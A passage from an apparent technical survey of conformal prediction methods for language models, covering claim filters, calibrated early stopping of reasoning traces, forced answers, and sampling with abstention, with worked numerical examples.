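Weighting doesn't help here, because the questions are the same as before, so every calibration example gets a weight of 1. Treating the other agents' messages as part of the input would make the weights depend on how common each kind of message will be, which anyone who controls those agents can change at will.

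Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage by enlarging the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only when one option remains would then act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% under the original calibration and no pressure. Recalibrating this way also requires knowing in advance which questions will come with such pressure.

Hu and Su did not test claim filters. A filter could plausibly have the same weakness if its scorer takes other agents' messages as input, but a scorer given only the claim and a trusted reference should be less exposed.

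### Declining to answer when something has changed

Even when nobody can predict the change, a system can try to detect it and decline to answer. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates plain instructions into formal logic and sets aside those that look unusual. It measures how far an instruction's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference set, and a conformal threshold limits the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary instructions the system sets aside. The threshold doesn't limit how many unfamiliar instructions the system accepts, and the paper acknowledges that no method with finite data can detect them all.

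Saeed and colleagues show that detecting a shift depends heavily on the choice of detector. When the topic changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings usually raised an alarm within a few dozen inputs. When the only change was in how often each option was correct, they detected it in at most 1% of cases, because each input still looked normal. A test that compared how often the model chose each option caught 95% to 99% of these shifts, but it needed about 36 inputs, which the system had already handled under the old threshold.

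They also used Learn then Test to limit the error rate among the inputs the model chose to answer, so declining to answer could not count as a success. The guarantee holds only for data like the calibration data. In 27 tests, covering nine kinds of shift with three training runs each, the error rate with the best-performing confidence score exceeded a 10% target 5 times for a small Qwen3 model and 3 times for a larger one. With standard conformal sets, which don't control this error rate, it exceeded the target 14 times for the small model and 9 times for the larger one. At a 5% target, the full system had no violations, but only because it answered none of the shifted inputs with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one.

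An alarm doesn't guarantee safe answers afterwards either. In simulations, streams of inputs switched to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the system moved to a stricter threshold after an alarm. The share of streams with an error rate above 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. Many of the errors on these questions were made with high confidence, so a stricter confidence threshold does little to remove them.

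## Why a filter for finished text makes a poor stopping rule

A filter runs only after the model has finished writing. By then the model has used computation on claims the filter will delete and on reasoning the answer may not have needed. Using the same scores and thresholds to stop the model earlier would save computation.

Wu and colleagues argue that this doesn't work, for four reasons:

1. Most conformal methods for language models process text that is already complete.
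2. They rely on other language models to score the intermediate steps.
3. Their thresholds are not calibrated for decisions that a system repeats throughout generation.
4. Computing the scores takes too long.

They also rule out the method of Quach and colleagues, because it needs an external verifier at each step and may add or remove text at any point.

Wu and colleagues argue this in a few sentences but do not test it. Their experiments compare their method with fixed token budgets, not with a filter. Whether they are right depends on why the system stops. It might end an answer because the text has become unreliable, or end a model's reasoning because the model has done enough work. A filter's guarantee can carry over to the first task but not to the second, and a faster or better scorer would not change that. Engineering can remove most of the other obstacles, though this often means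 losing content or using more computation.

### Cutting the text at the first doubtful claim

Suppose a system scores each claim as soon as the model writes it. The system discards the first claim that scores at or below the filter's threshold and ends the answer there. If the threshold is 0.75 and the claims would score 0.92, 0.85, 0.30, 0.88 and 0.95, the system keeps the first two claims, while a filter applied to the finished answer would keep four.

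Everything the system keeps, the filter would have kept too. If s₁, s₂, … are the scores in the order of writing and t is the threshold, the two sets of kept claims are

Filter = {i : sᵢ > t} and Cut = {i : s₁, …, sᵢ are all > t}.

Cut is a subset of Filter, so it can contain a false claim only if Filter does. Therefore

Pr(no false claim in Cut) ≥ Pr(no false claim in Filter) ≥ 1 − α.

Wu and colleagues do not consider this argument, which follows from the two definitions. It requires each claim's score to depend only on the text so far, so that the score would be the same in the finished answer, and it requires the system to leave the text before the cut as the model wrote it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, call methods with the second property prefix-preserving. They point out that researchers can test such methods by replaying stored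 text, because the decisions match those of a live run as long as the checks give the same results.

The argument also applies to the coherent factuality of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, because any opening part of a coherently factual answer is also coherently factual. If steps rely only on earlier steps, their graph filter keeps everything before the first doubtful step, so the shortened text is an opening part of the filter's output. The system doesn't need the graph while the model is writing. It also doesn't need a model to merge the claims, because the kept text is already continuous prose. However, it must hold back each claim until the claim has been scored, or the reader will see the doubtful one.

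The early cut can lose many claims that the filter would keep. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, and each independently has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold. On average, the filter keeps 27 claims and the early cut keeps fewer than nine. The guarantee doesn't limit this loss, since even an empty answer counts as correct.

Some of the loss is avoidable, because a threshold set for the filter is stricter than the early cut needs. The filter's safe threshold for a calibration answer is the highest score of any false claim. The safe threshold for the early cut is the lowest score among the claims up to and including the first false one, since one low score in that stretch ends the text in time. This threshold is never higher than the filter's. If an answer has two true claims scoring 0.85 and 0.35, then a false one scoring 0.90, the safe threshold is 0.90 for the filter but only 0.35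 for the early cut. Cheung and colleagues calibrate this kind of cut directly in CROP, although they apply it to completed traces.

Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule during generation. After each new step, their system computes a risk score for the whole graph so far and stops when the score first exceeds a calibrated threshold. They require that the score never fall as the graph grows, and they ensure this by adding a fixed penalty for each step. The penalty seems unnecessary, because they could calibrate on the score's running maximum instead. The running maximum never falls, and it first crosses any threshold at the same step as the score.

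With a target of 90%, the output had no false steps in 91% of cases on MATH, 92% on GSM8K and 90% on a question-answering dataset, but the system kept only 35%, 27% and 25% of the steps, respectively. The graph filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept close to 80% on MATH at the same target, although differences in scores and calibration sets probably account for part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues also offer a "no-miss" guarantee that the output includes every true step with a stated probability. At 90%, the system could remove only 7% of the steps on MATH, 4% on GSM8K and 10% on the question-answering dataset, and it left an average of about 0.5 false steps per answer. This guarantee has its own threshold, so a user can't have both guarantees at once. It covers only true steps that the model would have written, which may not include everything the question requires.

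### Scores that depend on later text

The subset argument fails if a claim's score changes as the answer grows. The components of existing filters differ in this respect:

| Component | What it needs | Use on unfinished text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a claim, given the earlier ones (Emmenegger and colleagues) | the text so far | works unchanged |
| Entailment by a reference text | the claim and the reference | works unchanged |
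| Frequency across alternative answers (Mohri and Hashimoto) | five other complete answers | possible, but the alternatives must come first |
| Descendant weighting (Rubin-Toles and colleagues) | the steps derived from a claim | impossible |
| Product of scores, highest first (Noh and colleagues) | all the claims | possible if one multiplies in the order of writing |
| Dependency graph (Rubin-Toles and colleagues) | all the claims | unnecessary for an early cut |
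| Threshold based on answer length (Cherian and colleagues) | the finished answer | impossible |

Frequency scoring could work on unfinished text, but the system would have to write five complete answers in order to shorten a sixth. The five alternative answers depend only on the question, so the system can write them in advance and compare each new claim with them as it appears. The comparison prompt would have to change, because it currently contains the full list of claims.

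Descendant weighting has no such workaround, because the steps derived from a claim don't exist yet when the system has to decide. The system can use the unweighted risk instead, which preserves the guarantee after recalibration but loses the extra content that weighting kept at strict targets.

Emmenegger and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the claim scores in the order the claims are written. No score exceeds 1, so the product cannot rise as the answer grows, and once it drops below a threshold it stays there. In Noh and colleagues' filter, by contrast, a later claim can change the order of multiplication.

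The first part of the objection therefore applies to some scores, but not to conformal prediction in general. Someone who wants to cut an answer off at the first doubtful claim can avoid this problem by choosing a score that uses only the text generated so far.

### Why true steps are not a reason to stop

With reasoning models, the aim is to end the reasoning trace once more work would not improve the answer. The usual intervention, which Nguyen and colleagues formalise, cuts the trace at some point t and adds a marker that ends the reasoning. The model then writes its answer:

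y⁽ᵗ⁾ ~ M(· | x, rₜ, end marker).

Here M is the model, x is the question and rₜ is the trace up to point t.

A factuality filter's guarantee does not cover y⁽ᵗ⁾, the answer a model gives after a forced stop. Wu and colleagues do not put the objection this way, but it follows from how filters are calibrated. The calibration set consists of answers that models completed normally, and the guarantee applies to claims selected from answers like those. The threshold was set without any examples of answers given after a forced stop. The subset argument doesn't extend the guarantee to y⁽ᵗ⁾ either, because y⁽ᵗ⁾ isn't part of anything the model would otherwise have written.

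In the slope problem from earlier, the first four of GPT-4's eight steps are true, each has the support it needs, and together they establish that p = 8. A filter with a perfect factuality score would keep all four. But the problem is to find p + q, and these steps don't determine q. A model that had to answer here would either guess or do the remaining work in its answer.

A low confidence score is a reason to cut off a factual answer, but usually a reason to let a reasoning model continue. Reasoning models try ideas, reject some and correct mistakes, so a trace that leads to the right answer can contain many false steps. A rule that cuts at the first doubtful claim would end such a trace at the first failed attempt.

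There is good evidence that forced answers differ from ordinary ones. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces on 500 MATH problems after 10% of their length. From that point, the model continued freely eight times and, in a separate test, had to fill in a final answer immediately. On 70% of problems, at least six of the eight free continuations reached the correct answer, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct.

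One problem was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight free continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50, and it stayed wrong until at least 80% of the way through the trace. For any one question, the gap between the free and forced success probabilities is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a large gap proves that forcing the answer changes the distribution a lot. Across the dataset, the gap shrank to less than 5 percentage points after 70% of the trace.

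This test was harsh because the model had at most 64 tokens and no room to explain. A gentler stop would probably do better, but part of the improvement may come from the model continuing to reason in its answer. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this after forced stops. They also found that the remaining reasoning justified some correct answers less well. Wu and colleagues cut answers with an unambiguous format to 200 characters to keep the model from reasoning further in them.

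A guarantee can cover forced answers if the calibration set contains them. This requires stopping each calibration trace at many points, recording the answer at each point and defining the loss on those answers. With 450 traces and 50 stopping points in each, the model has to generate 22,500 short answers, but only once.

Designing a stopping rule also requires deciding what counts as a mistake. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* counts questions that the model answers correctly with full reasoning but not when it exits early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) separates these premature exits from failures that more reasoning would not have fixed. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) likewise defines its losses on the stopping decision. These methods use much of the same statistics as factuality filters, but their guarantees apply to the final answer rather than to individual claims.

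### Checking the same trace many times

Suppose a system checks a trace 20 times before the model is ready to answer, and each check has a 5% chance of stopping it wrongly. If the checks are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for testing 20 thresholds, and the chance of at least one false stop is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each check has a 5% false-stop rate, the chance of at least one false stop over 50 independent checks is 92%. Keeping that chance at 5% over 20 independent checks would require a false-stop rate of about 0.26% per check.

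Real checks are not independent, because consecutive ones see almost the same text. The share of traces with at least one mistake could be anywhere from 5%, if all 20 checks fail on the same traces, to 100%, if no two checks ever fail on the same trace. A 5% error rate for a single check therefore gives little information about the whole trace. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) write in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* that the event to control is whether an unsafe stop ever occurs along the trace.

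This part of the objection applies to a threshold calibrated at one fixed point in a trace and then used at every step. It does not apply to cutting an answer at its first doubtful claim, because a filter's safe threshold already accounts for the highest-scoring false claim in the whole answer. The guarantee therefore limits the chance that any false claim gets through, however many claims the system checks.

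The solution is to calibrate the whole stopping policy, using one number per trace. The simplest example, in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), sets the limit at the k-th smallest length among the calibration traces, with the same k as before, and stops any new trace that exceeds it. For well-posed questions, the chance of a false stop is at most α, even if the system checks the length after every token. But at α = 10%, at least 90% of these traces run to their natural end, so the rule stops runaway reasoning but saves few tokens on ordinary questions.

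*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) applies the idea to a changing signal. Optimisation software often finds the best solution long before it can prove that no better one exists. In the paper's method, a neural network repeatedly estimates how far the current solution is from the best, and the software stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. For each calibration run, Clarke and Stellato find the lowest estimate that occurred by the time the solution was good enough. A threshold below that value could not have stopped the run too early. A single threshold set from these values covers the entire run without a correction for repeated checks. On six families of problems, the method cut solving time by more than 60% while guaranteeing a solution within 0.1% of the best with 95% probability.

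The same construction works for a reasoning trace if the system stops when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Calibration records the highest confidence in each trace before the model was ready to answer. Suppose nine traces give 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. For α = 20%, k is 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest value, 0.85, and the system stops the first time its confidence exceeds it. By the usual ranking argument, a new trace has at least an 80% chance of never exceeding 0.85 before the model is ready. The number of checks doesn't affect this guarantee, because the highest confidence accounts for all of them.

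"Ready" needs a careful definition. Clarke and Stellato's proof assumes that the solution never gets worse. That is reasonable for software that keeps the best solution it has found, but a reasoning model can reach a correct answer and then lose it. In Wang and Zhu's experiments with Qwen3-32B on MATH, agreement among free continuations fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% near the end. Nguyen and colleagues also found more reversals between right and wrong answers than random variation in the output would explain.

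A forced answer can be correct at one point in a trace and wrong later, so one can count a trace as ready only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. The guarantee then holds without assuming steady progress, but a late mistake moves that point towards the end and raises the threshold for all traces. Traces that never produce a correct answer need a separate rule, for example that any answer matching the one from the full trace counts as a success.

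### Letting the model continue from edited text

A system could also delete or rewrite a doubtful claim and let the model continue. The model writes each later claim in response to the text before it, so an edit changes everything that follows. The calibration answers were generated without such edits, so an answer edited during generation is no longer exchangeable with them.

The effect can be large. Suppose 70% of the steps a model proposes are true, and a check accepts 90% of true steps and 10% of false ones. Each proposal then has a 63% chance of being true and accepted, a 3% chance of being false and accepted, and a 34% chance of being rejected. If the system stops at the first rejection, a solution of up to ten steps has an 8% chance of containing a false step. If the system instead asks for another proposal after each rejection until it has accepted ten steps, that chance is 37%. The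 risk rises even though the check is the same, because many solutions that would have ended early now continue and have more chances to include a false step.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of final answers, the model rewrites the current step when the risk score is too high, then continues from there. Their theorem covers the text up to the stop but not the continuation. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting corrected 43% of the originally wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones, judged against a reference answer. The version that filtered complete traces corrected 12% and spoiled 70%.

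The two rates apply to different groups of questions, so the difference between them, 27 percentage points, is not the net gain that Wang and colleagues report. If the model originally answers more than about 73% of questions correctly, the spoiled answers outnumber the corrected ones and accuracy falls.

As with the rewriting system of Mo and colleagues, a valid guarantee would require calibrating the whole procedure, which means generating and labeling new text for each candidate threshold. A prefix-preserving rule leaves the text before the stopping point unchanged, so it can reuse the same stored traces for every threshold.

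### How much delay the checks add

Wu and colleagues are right that calling a language model at every step is slow, but the delay depends heavily on the kind of check. The rough estimates below are for a trace of 10,000 tokens in 50 steps. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 4 seconds to write each step and 200 seconds to write the whole trace. The check times are assumptions. In the first row, the model waits for each result before it continues.

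| Check after every step | Time per check | Time added over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply from a language model, writing paused | 2 s | 100 s |
| Short reply from a language model, writing continues | 2 s | about 2 s |
| Five complete continuations in parallel, writing paused | 98 s on average | 4,900 s |
| Small entailment model | 0.02 s | 1 s |
| Linear probe on hidden states | under 0.001 s | under 0.05 s |

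In the first case, each step takes 6 seconds instead of 4, so the system has to stop by step 33 to take no longer than it would without the checks. If the model keeps writing during the check, nearly all of this delay disappears. The result then arrives 2 seconds late, after the model has written about 100 unnecessary tokens.

Running checks in parallel doesn't remove the computation. If the validator rereads the whole trace each time, it reads 255,000 tokens over 50 checks, about 25 times the length of the trace. Storing its internal state between checks reduces this to 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues assume ideal storage of this kind in their comparison and count only the tokens that models generate. The computation is harder to reduce for a more elaborate filter. The eight queries per problem that Rubin-Toles and colleagues report would become 400 if a system repeated the whole procedure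 at every step.

Running complete continuations in parallel doesn't save time, because a continuation from the current step takes about as long as the rest of the trace, so its result arrives when the model would have finished anyway. Wang and Zhu's stopping method avoids the forced-answer problem by sampling eight free continuations and returning the majority answer. They report that it avoids 70–78% of the main trace, but this figure excludes the continuations. If the method stops after 10% of the trace and each continuation is as long as the remaining 90%, it generates 7.3 times as many tokens as a single full trace.

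Stopping early may save little time when the scores are slow to compute. Wang and colleagues' online system took 62.4 seconds per GSM8K question with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 67.7 seconds for filtering afterwards. Both versions used the same procedure for graphs and scores, so stopping early saved only 8% of the time.

A small entailment model is fast enough, but it needs a reference text, which is rarely available for a new reasoning problem. A linear probe needs only the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing. For a model with 32 billion parameters, applying the probe to one step takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to write one token. Wu and colleagues use such a probe for this reason. They still use a language model to label the probe's training examples, but the labeling is done before any user asks a question.

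## Controlling which answers are sampled

Editing an answer while the model is still writing it voids a filter's guarantee. Some methods avoid this problem by leaving every answer as the model wrote it and controlling which answers reach the user. Most of them draw several complete answers and choose among them. A few work on smaller units, such as the next token or a partly written text.

### Drawing answers until one is probably acceptable

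Quach and colleagues give the user a set of complete answers and guarantee that at least one is acceptable. An answer is acceptable if it passes an admission function, a yes-or-no test that usually compares the answer with a human reference. This guarantee is weaker than a claim filter's, because the other answers in the set can be false and the user doesn't know which one is acceptable.

If every draw had a 30% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, seven draws would be enough for a 90% guarantee, since the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or 8%. In practice nobody knows this chance and it differs between questions, so the method also uses the answers themselves:

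1. Draw a complete answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below λ₂. The score is the probability the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its overlap with an answer already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if the confidence in the whole set has reached λ₃.

Sampling stops after at most 20 answers. The confidence in a set can be the number of answers sampled, the sum of their quality scores, or the highest score.

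Quach and colleagues use Learn then Test because three thresholds can't be set by choosing a single cutoff from a sorted list. Ten values for each threshold already give 1,000 combinations, which have no natural order from most to least conservative. Pareto testing uses part of the calibration data to drop every combination that another beats on both error rate and efficiency, and to sort the rest by how likely they are to meet the target. Fixed-sequence testing on the remaining data then determines which combinations are valid, and the method picks a valid one that gives small sets and few unnecessary draws.

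The method returns no setting when no combination of thresholds is valid. For example, a 90% guarantee is impossible if the model produces an acceptable answer within 20 draws for only 85% of questions.

Quach and colleagues tested this on writing chest X-ray reports, summarising news articles, and answering trivia questions. The average error rate was at or just below the target on all three tasks. For trivia questions, using the quality scores made the sets less than half as large as drawing a fixed number of answers did. For the longer texts, the two approaches gave sets of similar size, but stopping based on the highest quality score generally wasted fewer draws.

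One of their X-ray examples shows how much the result depends on the admission function, which accepts a report if an automatic labeller assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. The method stopped at the third sampled report, which mentioned scarring at the top of the right lung. The radiologist had described scarring at the top of both lungs and the base of the left one. The labels don't distinguish left from right, so the report was accepted.

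At run time the method needs only the model's own probabilities and a measure of text overlap. Only calibration uses the admission function, so Wu and colleagues' objection that the method requires an external verifier at each step is wrong for the main procedure. An optional extension, which highlights individual sentences that are likely to be correct, does use an external verifier. It worked better with a separate classifier than with the model's probabilities.

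Wu and colleagues are right, though, that the method doesn't solve their problem. It never cuts an answer short, so it could only control how many traces a reasoning model generates, and the model would still have to generate each one in full.

### Cheaper calibration and an option to abstain

Calibration is expensive if a doctor has to judge 20 reports for every X-ray. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduce this cost by splitting the procedure into stages. Their method, SCOPE-Gen, first draws a set of answers, then removes near-duplicates, then removes answers of low quality. The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the first stage produces one and neither filter removes all of them, so the success probabilities multiply:

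P(success) = P(drawn) × P(survives the duplicate filter, given drawn) × P(survives the quality filter, given both).

Each of the three stages has one threshold, which ordinary conformal prediction can set using a separate part of the calibration data for each stage. For an overall error rate of 30%, each stage could have an error rate of about 11%, because 0.89³ is roughly 0.70.

Fewer answers need to be judged because each threshold depends only on when the first acceptable answer appears, so a judge who works through the answers in order can stop there. Learn then Test requires checking whether each combination of thresholds leaves an acceptable answer in the set, and the result can depend on any of the 20 answers.

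With 600 calibration examples and a tolerated error rate of 30%, the two methods compared as follows:

| Task | Judgements per example, Quach and colleagues | Judgements per example, SCOPE-Gen | Set size, Quach and colleagues | Set size, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| X-ray reports | 20 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| News summaries | 20 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

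SCOPE-Gen's guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test, because it holds only on average over calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues converted the stronger guarantee into an average one for the comparison, and this probably accounts for some of the difference in set size. Even the smaller sets are of doubtful use for X-rays. A doctor would receive about seven reports, with a 30% chance that none of them is acceptable. (These came from a small model based on GPT-2, and a current model would presumably need fewer.)

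In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) address the case where the model can't find an acceptable answer. They use calibration questions to choose the smallest number of draws for which an upper confidence limit on the failure rate is within the tolerance α. As in the earlier Learn then Test example, 450 calibration questions, a 10% tolerance and 95% confidence allow at most 34 failures. Trying several numbers of draws requires no correction for multiple testing, because extra draws can't increase the failure rate.

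If even the maximum number of draws fails this test, SAFER abstains from the whole task at that error rate, since the test can't identify which new questions are too hard. An earlier method, TRON, did not account for questions without an acceptable answer during calibration. Its error rate on trivia questions exceeded 6% for one model, against a target of 3%.

SAFER then filters the drawn answers by the model's own probabilities, using conformal risk control with a second tolerance β. This stage is calibrated only on questions whose drawn answers include an acceptable one. The combined error rate is at most α + β − αβ, or 14.5% for α = 5% and β = 10%. With these settings and Llama-3.1-8B, filtering reduced the average set for trivia questions from 7.9 answers to 5.5, and the error rate averaged 13.2%.

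Conformal risk control limits only the average error rate over calibration sets, so Wang and colleagues claim too much when they state that the combined limit holds with 95% confidence over calibration sets. The reported error rate varied by about 1.6 percentage points around its mean, so some runs probably exceeded 14.5%.

Neither SCOPE-Gen nor SAFER requires an external validator at run time, and neither can end an answer midway.

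### Sampling only from answers that score well

A set of answers is awkward for someone who wants one. Emmenegger and colleagues return a single complete answer by changing how likely each answer is to be drawn. They give an answer y with K claims the score S(y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K, where sᵢ is the confidence in claim i, assuming the earlier ones are correct. A potential function, which multiplies the model's probability for each answer, then excludes those that score below a threshold τ:

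Φ^τ(y | x) = 1 if S(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

p^τ(y | x) = p(y | x) · Φ^τ(y | x) / Z^τ(x).

Here x is the prompt, p is the model's distribution, and Z is the share of the model's answers to x that pass the threshold. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, with scores of 0.81, 0.60 and 0.15. At τ = 0.5, C fails, so A and B appear 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to keep drawing answers until one passes.

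If the scores were exact probabilities, τ = 1 − α would be enough, as with Noh and colleagues' product of scores, but real scores must be calibrated on labelled data. The product also makes short answers more likely to pass.

### Adding an abstention to the distribution

For some prompts, none of the model's answers may pass, which leaves nothing to sample from. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore mix in a fixed abstention, such as "I don't know who that is". Before the threshold applies, it has probability β and a score of 1, so it always passes. The chance of abstaining is then β / (β + (1 − β)Z), where Z is still the share of the model's own answers that pass. With β = 0.1:

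| Share of the model's answers that pass | Chance of abstaining | Average draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 92% | 9.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 10 |

Abstaining limits the average number of draws, but it also makes the system decline to answer easy questions one time in ten, even if every answer would pass.

A smaller β reduces that drawback but can make searches very long. Emmenegger and colleagues tested a limit of 50 draws. When no answer can pass, the chance of getting through 50 draws without an abstention is 0.5% for β = 0.1, but 61% for β = 0.01. When they counted every unsuccessful search as a false answer, the system missed strict targets at small values of β. When the system instead abstained after 50 draws, it met the target at every β they tried.

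### Calibrating with answers from the unmodified model

Testing each threshold directly would require new samples and new labels every time. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this by reweighting answers from the unmodified model. If only a fifth of the answers to a prompt pass the threshold, each passing answer is five times as likely under the restricted distribution, so its loss should count five times. In general the weight is 1/Z, where Z now includes the abstention. Their idealised rule draws one answer for each of n calibration prompts and picks the smallest τ for which

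(sum of weighted losses)/(n + 1) + 1/(β(n + 1)) ≤ α.

(To keep the weighted losses from rising with τ, the rule uses the value of Z at each answer's own score, which makes the weights slightly too large.)

The second term accounts for the new prompt. Since the abstention always passes, Z is at least β and the weight is at most 1/β. With β = 0.1 and n = 100, the term is 10/101, or about 0.099, so the method cannot achieve a target error rate below 9.9%, however good the answers are. With a 10% target, a single passing answer with a false claim would exceed the limit. A 5% target would require at least 199 prompts with β = 0.1, or 1,999 with β = 0.01.

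The idealised rule also requires the exact value of Z, which would mean going through every possible answer. The practical rule instead draws M answers per prompt (20 in the experiments) and calculates the chance that a random choice among the passing answers and the abstention contains a false claim:

H(τ) = (1 − β)(F/M) / (β + (1 − β)(P/M)),

where P is the number of answers that pass and F the number of those with a false claim. If 12 of 20 answers pass and three of them contain a false claim, H is 0.135/0.64, or 21%.

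Because H never exceeds 1, the correction for the new prompt falls to 1/(n + 1) and no longer depends on β. With 100 calibration prompts, the correction is 0.99%, so targets as low as about 1% are possible. In the biography experiment, which used 632 calibration prompts, the correction was 0.16%, compared with 1.6% under the idealised rule.

H can rise when a stricter threshold removes a correct answer and leaves the wrong ones. For example, if all four answers pass and two are wrong, H is 45%. Removing one of the correct answers raises H to 58%. The usual remedy is to take the highest value of H at the current threshold or any stricter one. In the experiments, this made the method only slightly more cautious than necessary.

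The smaller correction requires labeling 20 answers per calibration prompt instead of one. The exact guarantee covers only a system that also draws 20 answers at run time and chooses among those that pass. For a system that keeps drawing until an answer passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of answers per calibration prompt grows.

### Biographies and mathematics, compared with claim filtering

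Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter on biographies of 682 people and groups and on 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored the claims. They set β to 0.1 and averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 50 prompts for testing and the rest for calibration.

Both methods met the target factuality at every level and stayed close to it. They differed in what they left the user with.

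GPT-5.4 rated the biographies for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. As the target became stricter, the sampled biographies lost less quality than the filtered ones, and the advantage was mostly in completeness and helpfulness. This comparison excludes abstentions. When they were counted, the claim filter scored higher, because GPT-5.4 preferred a heavily cut biography to a refusal.

In mathematics, a solution counted as useful only if it reached the correct final answer. At targets of about 60% and above, the claim filter left a very large share of solutions incomplete. At strict targets, sampling gave more complete solutions than the filter, even with abstentions counted as failures. Among the solutions that sampling returned, the share that was complete rose with the target.

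The claim filter removes some claims from most answers, while sampling abstains on hard prompts and returns full-length answers to easy ones. At intermediate targets, the two methods kept about the same number of claims per prompt, and a similar share of those claims was true.

Sampling produced a slightly smaller share of biographies free of false claims, not counting abstentions, and this measure matters to readers. If the model has little information about a person, all its answers may contain errors, in which case the few that pass the threshold are wrong despite their high confidence scores.

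The mathematics result is a convincing argument against deleting steps one at a time, but a less convincing one against filtering in general. The comparison left out the graph filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, which is designed for reasoning whose steps depend on each other. Sampling also used far more computation. If each call to GPT-4o scores one claim, scoring 20 answers with ten claims each takes 200 calls, while filtering a single answer takes ten.

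The method therefore depends on an external validator at run time, and it scores only complete answers. The system could avoid some of this work by abandoning an answer as soon as the product of its claim scores falls below τ, since the product can't rise afterward, and starting another. With τ = 0.5 and claim scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the product falls to 0.486 after the third claim, so the system would stop there. This would not change which answers pass, so the guarantee would still hold. But it only discards failed drafts sooner, and the user still receives an answer that the model finished.

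### Why covering the next word does not make an answer correct

A vocabulary is finite, so standard conformal prediction can work on one token at a time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) applied it to top-p sampling, a common way of generating text. At each step, top-p sampling draws the next token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, one might expect the group to contain the right token 90% of the time.

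Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with OPT models on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, treating the actual next word as the correct one. The models were overconfident, especially where they seemed most certain, and the larger models were slightly worse. To reach 90% coverage, the researchers set a separate value of p for each of ten levels of uncertainty. The calibrated text was about as good as ordinary top-p text, scoring 0.933 versus 0.920 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing, and 0.840 versus 0.843 on another measure.

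Neighbouring words are not exchangeable, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to a calibration set made of whole sentences. Calibrating on a single word from each sentence largely avoids this problem, and it gave similar results.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee applies to the group of candidates, but the reader sees only the one the model draws. Suppose a model has to continue "Marie Curie was born in", and the group is "Warsaw" (70%), "Poland" (15%) and "Paris" (10%). The group contains the right word, but the model will still write "Paris" about one time in ten. Calibration can make such errors more likely, because correcting for overconfidence means adding less probable words to the group.

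The guarantee also does not carry over from one word to the next. If each step independently has a 90% chance of covering the right token, the chance that all of the first 100 steps do so is about 0.003%. The calibration also uses text written by people, not by the model. Once the model has written "Paris", it is continuing a false sentence, and the Wikipedia article no longer provides a right next word for comparison.

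*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) applies conformal prediction to whole sequences using beam search. At each step, beam search extends a fixed number of partial texts by one token and keeps the most probable results. The simpler of the paper's methods runs beam search to the end, then discards finished sequences that score below a calibrated threshold. It can't recover a sequence that the search has dropped. In a task of predicting the products of chemical reactions, a beam of five contained the right sequence only 64% of the time. With a threshold that kept 95% of those correct sequences, overall coverage was 61%.

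Their other method lets the width of the beam vary. At every step it keeps all partial sequences that score above a threshold for that step. To set the thresholds, it goes through the calibration sequences token by token and discards the lowest-scoring ones at each step. If it discards k_l of the n sequences at step l, the right sequence survives all L steps with probability

1 − (k₁ + … + k_L)/(n + 1) ≥ (1 − α)^L,

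where α is the error rate for a single step. At 1% per step, the lower bound is 95% after five tokens but 61% after 50. With 999 calibration sequences and one discarded per step, coverage falls to 90% after 100 tokens. Keeping it at 90% over a trace of 10,000 tokens would take about 100,000 calibration traces, unless most steps discard nothing.

Unlike the guarantee for single tokens, this one applies to the complete answer. But it suits only tasks with one correct sequence, such as the additions and chemical reactions that Deutschmann and colleagues tested. In ordinary prose, a correct answer can have thousands of wordings, and knowing that the set contains the reference wording is little help in judging whether its other answers are true. The user also still has to pick an answer from the set.

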